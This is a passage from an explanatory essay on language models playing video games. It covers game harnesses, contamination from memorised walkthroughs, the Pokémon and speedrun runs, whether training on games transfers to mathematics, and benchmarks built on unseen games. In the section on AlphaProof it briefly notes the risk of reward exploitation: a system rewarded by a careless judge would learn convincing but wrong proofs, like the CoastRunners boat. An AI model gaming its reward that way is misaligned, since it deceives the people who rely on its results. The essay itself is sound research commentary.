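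The two parts of the harness, memory and a text description of the board, helped in different games. In Sokoban, o4-mini scored 1.3 with neither, 1.3 with memory and 5.3 with the description. It could evidently plan some solutions but could not reliably read the picture. In 2048, GPT-4o's score rose from 70.4 to 107.0 with memory, but only to 73.3 with the description. Random play scores 100.4, so memory moved GPT-4o from clearly worse than chance to slightly better.

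Some of these gains come from a different model, o3, which wrote the lessons in the memory part and described the screen in Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney. A weak model using the harness therefore had advice from one of the strongest models in the test. The scores are still useful for comparing models that received the same advice, but they overstate what the weaker ones could do alone.

### Remembering the script

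Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. For a game, this can mean maps, dialogue or complete solutions. The reinforcement learning agents that failed on new levels had memorised the levels they trained on, whereas a language model may have memorised other people's accounts of a game. The model's first attempt at the game may therefore not be a test on unseen material.

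*lmgame-Bench* tested two of its games for contamination. For Super Mario Bros., it shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models to put them back in order. The best model placed about 31% correctly, compared with 9% for random guessing. Models that did better at this also tended to rank higher in the game, but with only six models the correlation was not statistically significant.

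The result was clearer for Ace Attorney. The researchers asked models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases, then measured how closely the text matched the real script. Across 11 models, those that matched the script more closely tended to score higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77. The researchers then replaced the names of characters and objects with labels such as "Evidence A", paraphrased the story, told the models to forget the game and required a reason for each action. The correlation fell to 0.62 and was no longer significant.

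The researchers' claim that the correlation disappeared is too strong. They had only six models for the second measurement, and with six models a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Memory could still have a considerable effect at the measured value of 0.62. The first correlation could also have arisen because stronger models both remember more text and reason better about a trial.

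Memory of a well-known game can also hurt a model's play. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up versions of Pokémon and expected to need tea in one that requires soda.

### The Pokémon runs

Pokémon became the best-known public test of language models in games. The player walks through towns and caves, catches and trains creatures, and must earn eight badges, each by beating a gym leader, before the final battles. Losing a battle sets the player back some time but does not end the game, so a persistent player can recover from many mistakes.

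According to qingze, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 35,000 actions in 2025 to get near the third gym in Pokémon, using a harness that gave it a route finder and text from the game's memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game, in 406.5 hours over two attempts according to Fujinuma and colleagues. Later that year, GPT-5 completed Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. In the sequel, Pokémon Crystal, GPT-5.1 needed about 108 hours and Gemini 3 Pro about 424.

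Later models were clearly better, but these figures don't measure by how much. The runs used different versions of the game and different harnesses. A "step" can be one button press in one harness and a walk across a town in another. The hours a run takes depend on how quickly the model's servers reply as well as on how well the model plays.

In 2026 the harnesses provided much less help. Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, from raw screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. In July, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness. Neither announcement included how long the model took or how many steps it used.

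That month, qingze tried to reproduce the start of Anthropic's run. Each turn, the harness gave Fable 5 one screenshot, the model's own notes and one tool for pressing buttons. Every 20 turns, the model summarised what had happened and the harness deleted the old images. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. The run supports Anthropic's claim only for the opening part of the game.

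The logs also contain signs that Fable 5 remembered a walkthrough. At turn 78, it wrote in its notes that it would have to fetch "Oak's Parcel" from a shop, 141 turns before the game first mentioned the item. It also used English place names, although this copy of the game was in Chinese. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but an instruction can't remove knowledge from a model.

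Fable 5's achievement still has some value even if it remembered the plot, because it had to recognise walls, menus and people in small pictures and recover when it got stuck. But a walkthrough gives the order of the tasks, and working out that order is much of what makes a long game difficult for a newcomer.

In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze tested how much the walkthrough helped by giving the same model and harness a fan-made Pokémon game that came out in January 2026 and has almost no guides. After 2,000 turns, Fable 5 was in the middle of the first mission, a point a person would reach in roughly 40 to 60 minutes. The same number of turns in FireRed had covered two and a half to three hours of human play. The model used the word "blocked" 905 times in the new game and 264 times in FireRed. It learned how menus and catching worked and won a rematch after writing a plan for it, but it walked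 past a Pokémon Center and could not find the building again when it needed to go there for an errand.

The threefold difference doesn't measure how much memory contributes, because it comes from single runs of two different games, and the new one begins in a more confusing building. FireRed with the towns rearranged, as qingze proposes, would be a cleaner test. A third run fits the memory explanation less well. In Pokémon Crystal, Fable 5 failed to cross one early road in 763 turns with several restarts, even though guides to Crystal have been online for decades. The difficulty of a particular map may matter as much as how well the model remembers it.

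### Racing the record

Once several models can finish a game, finishing it is no longer a useful test. Speedrunners try to complete a game as fast as possible, often by using details of its physics that the designers never noticed. Fujinuma and colleagues test language models on speedrunning in nine games, including three Mario games, Pokémon, the strategy game Civilization and open-source games that resemble famous ones. They compare the number of frames a model needs with human records.

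In the online setting, the model looks at the screen and picks the next one or two actions, as in the runs above. Three models earned the first badge in Pokémon Blue: Claude Opus 5 in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474, and Grok 4.6 in 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames. At the Game Boy's rate of about 60 frames per second, the record takes about 11 minutes and Opus 5's run takes about 45.

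In the offline settings, the model writes a complete list of button presses, frame by frame, and the harness plays it without the model reacting to the game as it runs. The model then learns whether it reached the goal, and either how long it took or how far it got. It can submit 200 lists. Some models started with nothing, and others with a slow list that works. In a third version, the model could also test up to 200 lists of its own before each submission. The table shows the frames needed to finish the first level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game. The percentages in the paper imply a human record of about 1,730 frames.

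| Model | Starting with nothing | Starting with a slow list (9,498 frames) | Slow list, with up to 200 tests per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | Never finished | 8,887 | 2,228 |

A working list of button presses made most of these models much slower, probably because such a list is fragile. If the character jumps a few frames earlier, every later press comes at the wrong moment and the run fails. A model with one try per turn therefore does best to trim the list slightly and keep the same route, while a model with many tries can risk replacing the route.

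No model matched a human record in any game, and the best average result was more than twice the record time. Models came close in short levels. GLM 5.2 finished the first level of Super Mario Land within 3% of the record after testing 220,000 lists over about 114 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol shortened an expert's 18,834-frame list for the whole of Super Mario Bros. by three frames.

An offline result is a fixed sequence of actions, like those of the Brute, the algorithm that replayed Atari games without using the screen image. Finding a fast sequence may require a good understanding of the game's physics, but hundreds of thousands of tries can replace some of that knowledge. It is impossible to tell from the frame count alone how much each contributed.

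The researchers also paired Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar open-source game that is much rarer on the internet, and had ten models improve a working list for each. No model improved the Pokémon list by more than 1%. The best two improved the Tuxemon list by 6.9% and 5.9%, but four of the ten never submitted a list that reached the first gym. The models' rankings in the two games had a correlation of −0.18. Fujinuma and colleagues consider this consistent with contamination, but the evidence is weak because differences of less than 1% between models in Pokémon could easily be chance, and random rankings would also give a correlation near zero.

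### Writing games and playing them

In a spring 2026 interview, Julian Togelius, who directs the Game Innovation Lab at New York University (NYU), discussed why language models can write a playable game from a single prompt but play games badly. NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes his verdict on the models he had tested: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

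He explains this by calling programming itself a "well-behaved game", Smith reports in *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*. A program either runs or produces an error message, and a failed test usually points to the faulty part. According to 1440's *Large language models struggle to play video games, despite coding them easily*, playing is harder because games differ greatly from each other, models have few recordings of play to learn from, and many games require a sense of space that models lack. A model can also write a simple platform game by copying the pattern of thousands of existing ones, but playing that game requires timing a jump on one particular screen.

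The verdict no longer fits the best models. Besides FireRed, OpenAI lists two successes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the card game Slay the Spire and the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. The model also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ends, so that data can't have included a guide to the game. It could have included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire, however, and a card game requires little spatial reasoning. OpenAI chose these examples to show its model at its best and doesn't say how many attempts failed. The examples are enough to refute "all of them", but not to establish that such models play an arbitrary game well. Togelius based his verdict on less familiar kinds of games, and a later section covers tests that use them.

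His explanation has held up better than his verdict. Playing in the offline setting of *SpeedrunBench* resembles programming, since the model edits a text, runs it and reads the outcome. With more runs per turn, the four models that began with a slow list for SuperTux finished four to five times faster. But three of them had done almost as well without a starting list and with only one run per turn. Frequent feedback helped most with improving on a bad start. More feedback also meant more attempts, though, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

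### Training on Sokoban and Tetris

If models program well because programming gives them clear feedback in training, they should also be able to learn to play games well, since games keep score automatically. *lmgame-Bench* trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on either Sokoban puzzles with a single box or Tetris on a four-by-four board. It then tested the model on other tasks, including Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a described product. The table gives success rates in per cent.

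| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same size as in training | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two kinds of block | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
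| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban tripled the model's success rate in Blocksworld and nearly tripled it in WebShop, but did not improve its mathematics and made it worse at database queries. Most of the tests used 256 problems, so differences of about three points could be due to chance.

In the table, the prompt told the model to write down its thoughts before acting. When the researchers removed that instruction, the untrained model scored 37.9% in WebShop, about twice the trained model's score in the table, and Sokoban training raised this to 43.8% at most. In Sokoban itself, the untrained model scored 21.1% without written thoughts, and the better of two trained versions scored 24.6%. Much of the improvement in the table may therefore have come from learning to handle the thinking format within a short reply. This doesn't explain all of the improvement, because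 both trained versions scored above 32% in the easier Tetris without written thoughts, up from 1.6% before training. One of them also reached 23.1% in the grid form of Blocksworld, up from 12.8%, while the other hardly improved there.

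## Whether training on games helps outside them

Skills learned in a game could carry over to other tasks, and researchers tested this by training a small language model on Sokoban and Tetris. Researchers could also develop a learning method on games and then train it from scratch on something else, or restate a problem as a game and have a game-playing program solve it. Each of these claims needs separate evidence. For example, a trained AlphaZero can only play its board game, but its method led to programs that multiply matrices faster and prove theorems.

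### Snake and mathematics

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with seven billion weights that processes text and images, on two simple games. They call the approach Visual Game Learning, or ViGaL. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board, and the model identifies the best and worst next moves in a given position. In Rotation, it receives two views of an object and identifies whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earns 1 point, and correct formatting adds 0.1. The model trained on 36,000 examples of each game and no mathematics problems.

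The table compares it with two models that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model on mathematical data. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Tests | Before game training | After both games | MM-Eureka (mathematics) | OpenVLThinker (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 47.8 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 | 28.4 | 56.4 |
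| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D objects | 54.9 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| University-level questions | 45.7 | 47.7 | 46.4 | 38.5 |

Xie and colleagues emphasise their model's lead of 28.7 points over MM-Eureka in geometry, but that lead comes from one of the two geometry tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the original Qwen model 45.6%. A drop that large looks more like a problem with the form of MM-Eureka's answers than a loss of skill in geometry. On the other test, MM-Eureka scored higher, by 53.1% to 51.0%. The lead over OpenVLThinker in geometry is only 0.7 points. The table therefore supports the more modest claim that two simple games helped about as much as these particular courses of mathematical training.

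The best control used Snake alone and replaced the correct moves with random ones. The model's average over the first three groups of tests rose from 49.1% to 62.3% with correct moves, but only to 49.4% with random ones. If the model had only been learning to format its answers, random moves should have produced much of the gain, assuming that run still rewarded correct formatting. Copying doesn't explain the gain either, because the model's mathematics average fell to 38.0% when the researchers trained it to imitate answers from the same Snake data.

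Two other details weaken the result for mathematics. About 70% of the average gain came from the questions about 3D scenes, while mathematics itself improved by only 1.7 points. The training prompts also included advice written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances. Without that advice, training on Snake raised the mathematics average only from 47.7% to 48.0%. The model's answers also grew longer during training. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of better reasoning, but their controls don't hold length fixed, so the extra length may itself have helped.

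### Self-play with three small games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a simple negotiation game. One network plays both sides and receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because one side may have an advantage, the method compares each result with a running average for that game and side:

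A = R − b

R is the result, b is the player's average result, and A is the signal the model learns from. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win (R = 1) gives A = 0.6 for the first player and A = 1.4 for the second. When the average was not subtracted, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

The researchers tested five models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of science and general-knowledge questions. For comparison, they trained copies to imitate a larger model's play in 25,000 games it won.

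| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2 points or less. Much of the improvement may therefore come from skills that any further training would teach, such as giving a complete answer in the expected form. The game results are consistent with this. Over six games, three of them new, a base model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 18.7% of the time before self-play and 59.5% afterwards. A model with ordinary instruction training won 57.6% of the time. In Pig Dice, which depends heavily on luck, the base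 model won only 0.2% of its games, probably because it made illegal moves or never stopped in time.

Liu and colleagues offer another explanation: the games teach general habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 look for such habits in the models' written work. Late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, but it found expected-value calculations in 78% of the games and only 28% of the solutions. Both habits could have become more common without the games causing the change in mathematics. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not help, so the content of the games mattered, at least for keeping training from going wrong. The main results include no model trained on mathematics problems, so they don't show whether games are better for training than ordinary reasoning data.

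### Follow-ups in 2026

*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which set out to improve on SPIRAL, only partly replicated its results when running the official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition mathematics problems, the trained model scored 45% and the untrained one 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The difference between 45% and 50% is two problems if each model answered once, while Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem. The rerun did confirm a large gain on Minerva, another mathematics test, from about 24% to 42.3%.

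In Feng and colleagues' method, GPT-4 grades the reasoning in each game. Abstract reasoning, such as listing cases, earns the full reward for a win, while reasoning specific to that game earns less. The model trained this way scored 60% on AMC-23. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4's grading rather than from the games.

Unlike SPIRAL, *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compares training on games with training on ordinary reasoning data. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B by the same method, one on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three on 3,100 puzzles and short reasoning problems from the Reasoning Gym collection. The original model got 56.0% right, the programming model 59.0%, the mathematics model 62.3% and the games model 63.5%.

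The games model's lead over the mathematics model is fragile. When answers had to be shorter, the mathematics model did better or the difference was inconclusive. Each kind of training was run only once, so a repeat could reverse the order. The comparison may also favour games, because each game provides a new instance, while the other two models were trained repeatedly on the same 100 problems.

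After game training, the average answer here became about a third shorter, whereas ViGaL's answers became longer. The share of answers cut off at the length limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5%, and finishing more answers could account for part of the 7.4-point gain over the untrained model. The games model made no clear progress on tasks less like puzzles. Its score on recent mathematics competitions went from 78.6% to 78.4%. Its scores on two tests of repairing real software went from 9.6% to 7.2% and from 8.0% to 8.9%, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues consider neither change conclusive.

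*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a more favourable result for mathematics. After a seven-billion-weight model was trained only on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, the share of very hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The improvement on any single attempt can be much smaller. If all the problems were equally hard, these figures would imply that the success rate per attempt rose from about 0.5% to about 1.4%. The gain may still be useful, since a user who can check answers can keep one that works.

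### Methods and problems beyond games

Methods developed on games have been easier to apply elsewhere than the skills agents learn by playing them. OpenAI tested the training algorithm PPO on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017 and later used it to train language models on human feedback. This is little evidence of what a game-playing agent understands, since researchers transferred the method and the language models learned their task from new data.

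Restating a problem as a game goes further, because solving the game then solves the original problem. DeepMind did this in 2022 with AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. The saving adds up in large matrices, because a computer can split them into smaller and smaller blocks and apply the same method at each level.

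A smaller problem shows how such a search can become a game. To compute ac + ad + bc + bd, the player starts with a table that has rows *a* and *b*, columns *c* and *d*, and a 1 in each cell to represent one of the four products. On each move, the player gives every row and column a weight, then subtracts from each cell its row's weight times its column's weight. The player wins when every cell is zero. Clearing one cell at a time takes four moves, which correspond to four multiplications. Giving every row and column a weight of 1 clears the table in one move, which corresponds to the single multiplication (a + b) × (c + d).

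For matrices, the table needs a third dimension to record which entry of the answer each product belongs to. The two-by-two case gives a four-by-four-by-four block containing eight ones, which Strassen's method clears in seven moves, one for each multiplication. AlphaTensor loses a point for each move, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores highest. For four-by-four matrices, it found a method with 47 multiplications, two fewer than applying Strassen's method twice, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

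*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that treats a proof as a game. It works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The state is what remains to be proved and the available assumptions. A move is a proof step, which Lean either rejects or carries out. AlphaProof wins when nothing remains to be proved. For example, to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", it can first split the goal into proving Q and proving P, then use one move to prove each from the assumption.

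According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements that the system had automatically translated into Lean. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a score equivalent to a silver medal. Human contestants have nine hours, but the systems needed several days of computation, according to the researchers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

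Like game-playing agents, both programs need a fast, reliable way to check huge numbers of attempts, far more than any team of mathematicians could grade by hand. The check also has to resist exploitation, since a program rewarded for convincing a careless judge would learn to write convincing but wrong proofs, much as the boat in CoastRunners learned to circle. Nobody has an equivalent of Lean for judging whether a divorce settlement is fair or a history of a war is good. Even in mathematics, Lean checks only the statement it receives. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a mistranslation could have led to a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

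### What chess lessons do for children

People don't easily transfer skills from games either. In *Beyond the 64 Squares*, Sala and Gobet combined 24 studies of school chess lessons, covering 5,221 participants, to test whether the lessons improved mathematics, reading and general cognitive skills. Blanch (2022) gives the average effect from their 2016 analysis as 0.338 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.242 to 0.435). If scores follow a bell curve, the average child with chess lessons would do better than about 63% of children without them, compared with 50% if the lessons had no effect.

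Even this may overstate the benefit. *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, a later analysis of chess, music and working-memory training, found smaller effects in better-designed studies. One likely reason is the choice of comparison group. Children may do better for a while after starting any exciting new activity, so a fair study gives the comparison group something new as well. Studies of music and memory training that do this tend to find smaller effects.

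Blanch also describes a study in which chess helped primary-school children solve mathematical problems only when the lessons taught general strategies for chess problems. Advice plays a similar role in ViGaL. In both cases, the benefit to mathematics may come more from the instruction than from the game, although one study of children and one of a language model can't establish a common cause.

### Wide transfer as a test of understanding

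Poor transfer to mathematics doesn't show that a program fails to understand the game it was trained on. Chess grandmasters understand chess whether or not it has improved their algebra, and it would be unfair to hold a program to a stricter standard. Success at distant tasks is also weak evidence of understanding, because a model trained on Snake or poker can improve at them by learning to finish its answers, which requires no grasp of either game.

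The failures in earlier sections are more serious than failures on unrelated tasks because they happened in situations close to the original game. Breakout with a raised paddle is still a game about balls and paddles, and a larger ring of stones in Go is captured by the same rule as a smaller one. There is no sharp line between such variants and different tasks, but one useful test is whether the knowledge that explains a player's success in the original game would be enough in the new one. Knowing how bishops move doesn't help anyone factor a polynomial, but it is enough to work out what happens if bishops may move only forwards. A chess player who couldn't work that out would give us reason to doubt that they understood the game.

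## Tests that use games the player has not seen

If a chess game allows bishops to move only forwards, a player can still use most of what they know. In an entirely new game, an agent has no old policy to use, and Chollet's program of stored situations contains none that are relevant. Several groups of researchers therefore test understanding by watching how a player handles a game it has never seen. Their designs differ, and each allows some way of scoring well without learning much about the game.

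### What the tester has to decide

Suppose the new game is a puzzle with four possible moves at every turn, and the player can win in five moves. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five moves. A player with a copy of the game can try them all in well under a second and pick one that wins, without learning what the pieces do. To test whether the player can learn that, the tester has to withhold the copy.

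Using an unseen game may not be enough to test understanding. If the tester provides the rules in a form a computer can run, the player can build its own copy of the game. If the tester hides the rules but allows thousands of attempts, the player can try sequences of moves in the game itself. And if the puzzle came from a website, the player may already know the answer. The tester therefore has to decide whether to reveal the rules, whether the player may simulate moves, how much practice to allow and who supplies the games, and a loose choice on one can undo a strict choice on another.

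### Rules handed over at the start

General Game Playing, a competition that dates from 2005 and owes much to Michael Genesereth of Stanford University, gives programs the complete rules of each game. According to Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, the programs play each other on standard laptops and receive the rules, written in a formal language, only at the start, so developers can't tailor them to a particular game. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019) explains the motive by noting that a world-class poker program is unlikely to play chess or Go anywhere near as well.

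In plain English, one such rule for tic-tac-toe might be "a player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn". Other rules specify the board after the mark and the conditions for winning. A program can combine these rules to derive every legal move, every next position and the winner, so they amount to a simulator. The program can then search for good moves as a chess program does, but only because the organisers gave it the transition function. The competition measures how well a player uses complete knowledge of a game and provides little evidence of how it would acquire that knowledge.

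Scientific American proposes a version in plain English, the "Gardner test". It is named after Martin Gardner, who wrote for the magazine about variants such as reverse tic-tac-toe, in which the first player to get three in a row loses. The AI learns the rules when the game begins and must play without human help. It fails if it breaks any rule. The first games could include Connect Four, Hex, Pentago and games from Gardner's own collection.

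The strict standard tests whether a player follows the rules more than whether it understands the game, since a player can make only legal moves and still lose every game. Switching the rules to English also has a limited effect, because a language model that programs well can translate them into code and use that code to search for moves. The test is then General Game Playing with an added translation step, though a correct translation would still be good evidence that the model understood the rules.

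Connect Four and Hex are hardly a surprise to a model that has read about them, so a tester might disguise familiar games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) did this with tic-tac-toe, using several equivalent sets of rules, one of them based on a magic square. The usual version of that disguise has two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a grid:

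| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do, so the two games are the same. Each model played 100 games under each set of rules. The models could often adapt, which suggests that they weren't relying only on memorised positions, but they were unreliable even at games this simple. Some of them named tic-tac-toe in their reasoning, and a model that has recognised the game can draw on what it remembers, though recognising it is also an achievement.

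### Hidden games in a description language

The organisers of the General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, keep its test games secret. They use the Video Game Description Language to make new games with little effort. Each game is defined in a short file that lists the objects, what happens when two of them touch, and what ends the game. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) argues that adding more varied games to a benchmark gradually widens the range of mental skills a player needs.

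In the competition's original form, an agent cannot read this file but can try out moves in a simulator. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020) reports that most successful entries used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many sequences of moves in the simulator and spends more effort on those that are going well. Other competitive entries evolved whole sequences of moves, keeping and varying the best. Neither method requires the agent to learn anything it could use in the next game. In a later learning track, agents had no simulator and had to learn a new game quickly.

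*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the framework for language models. It removed the simulator and revealed the rules, translated into sentences such as "If the avatar touches a key, the key disappears and the avatar obtains it." At every step the model received the rules, a map made of text characters, its own position and the available actions, but no record of its earlier moves.

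GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played 540 levels from 118 games, each level once. It won 63 levels, or about 12%. The paper's overall win rate is 10.27%, probably because it averages by game. About half of the model's actions had a useful effect. The others included walking into walls, doing nothing and undoing a recent move.

The researchers also compared six models on six of the games. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the puzzles, winning 50.0% of its games in Sokoban and 54.5% in Escape. An agent trained with PPO won 12.0% in each, but 64.0% in the shooting game Aliens. Search-based agents were more reliable overall than the language models, but they had the advantage of being able to simulate moves.

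These models failed even though they were given the rules, so discovering how the game worked was not their main difficulty. Li and colleagues blame errors about space and about which symbol stood for which object. The models' lack of memory also limits what the test can show. A model that walks into a wall sees the same map on its next turn and may do it again, and it cannot improve with practice. The researchers tried adding up to 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) of history, but this did not improve results in most games.

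Togelius, one of the researchers behind GVGAI-LLM, gave his blunt verdict on language models after updating a game benchmark that had run for seven years, according to NYU. That benchmark is presumably GVGAI-LLM. Its published scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they explain his verdict but don't show how a late-2026 model would do.

### Popular games, rebuilt

A game that researchers write in a small description language may have little in common with the games people choose to play. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore started with games on the market. They argue that people design games around skills that matter in life, so a broad sample of human games would also sample human intelligence.

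The researchers collected 7,500 entries from Apple App Store charts in 15 countries, along with 500 independent games from the PC store Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to select those that could work as short browser games with a score and that required no specialised knowledge. For each of the 100 that remained, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version, and a researcher played it and asked for changes, about five times on average. A game took roughly 30 minutes to produce.

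The human baseline came from 106 people recruited online. They played ten of the games for two minutes each and could not return to a game later. Seven models, all from 2025, had the same two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while the model chose its key presses for the next second. These pauses stretched many runs to at least 20 minutes. Each model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes.

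The researchers scored each game as

score = 100 × (model's score / median human score), with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000

They then took the geometric mean, the hundredth root of the product of the 100 scores, so that a few very high scores couldn't dominate the result. The best model reached 8.5% of the human median. The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

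That figure, about a twelfth of human level, combines scores that fell into two groups. On 30% to 40% of the games, the models made almost no progress, scoring below 1% of the human median. On most of the others they scored 10% to 30% of the median, and they beat the median person in a handful of easy games.

A model that scores 25 on 65 games and the minimum of 1 on the other 35 has an ordinary average of 16.6 and a geometric mean of 25^0.65, or about 8.1. If the minimum were 0.1 and the model scored that on the same 35 games, the geometric mean would drop to about 3.6. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how the researchers score near-total failure. The models were far behind people under any of these methods.

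Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because the models did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games where timing matters little. They did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world works.

Two minutes of play is enough to measure a first encounter with a game, but not much of the learning that follows. Some games were also more familiar to some players than to others. Ying and colleagues asked people how closely the rebuilt games matched the mechanics of the originals, and the average rating was 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. This similarity supports their claim to have sampled real human games, but it also means that anyone who had played an original, each of which had at least 10,000 reviews, started with a good idea of what to do.

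### The top hundred games

In 2026, Togelius, Yannakakis and Earle proposed a much harder test. A system would have to play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no earlier training on them and in about the time a person needs. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* estimates that a skilled player needs perhaps tens of hours per game. Togelius says in NYU Tandon's *How games teach AI to learn for itself* that a system with some proficiency at the top hundred games would have "something akin to general intelligence".

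The time limit is too short for ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs far more practice, but long enough for a player to improve over many sessions, unlike AI GameStore's two minutes. Language models may have trouble using that time. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), AI systems played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and showed little evidence of learning from experience.

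According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, the proposal describes its challenge as one "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". Google DeepMind might disagree that no one is seriously attempting it. Its agent SIMA 2, unveiled in 2025, builds on the language model Gemini and plays 3D games, including some it did not train on. In DeepMind's tests in unfamiliar games, including the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed more tasks than its predecessor.

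However, a person gave SIMA 2 those tasks in words, so it did not have to work out what to aim for or finish a whole game. Minecraft is also among the most thoroughly documented games, so its rules can't have been new to Gemini even if its controls were new to SIMA 2. Google DeepMind (2026) describes partnerships with studios such as Hello Games and Coffee Stain. Under this arrangement, the company that builds the agent also decides which games to exclude from its training.

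The table compares the designs. ARC-AGI-3, which hides both the rules and the goal, is the subject of the next section.

| Test | Rules | Simulating moves | Practice before scoring | Source of the games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Game Playing | Given in a formal language | Possible from the rules | None, apart from preparation at the start | Competition organisers |
| General Video Game AI, original form | Hidden | Simulator supplied | None | Organisers, in a description language |
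| General Video Game AI, learning track | Hidden | Not allowed | Limited, on some levels | The same |
| GVGAI-LLM | Given in English | No simulator | None, and no memory of earlier moves | The same collection |
| AI GameStore | A description | No simulator | None; two minutes of scored play | Popular games, rebuilt by a language model |
| Gardner test (proposed) | Given in English | Possible if the AI writes its own simulator | None | Known strategy games and variants |
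| Top 100 (proposed) | Whatever the game teaches its players | No simulator | As long as a person needs | Commercial studios |

### How quickly people learn, and what they bring

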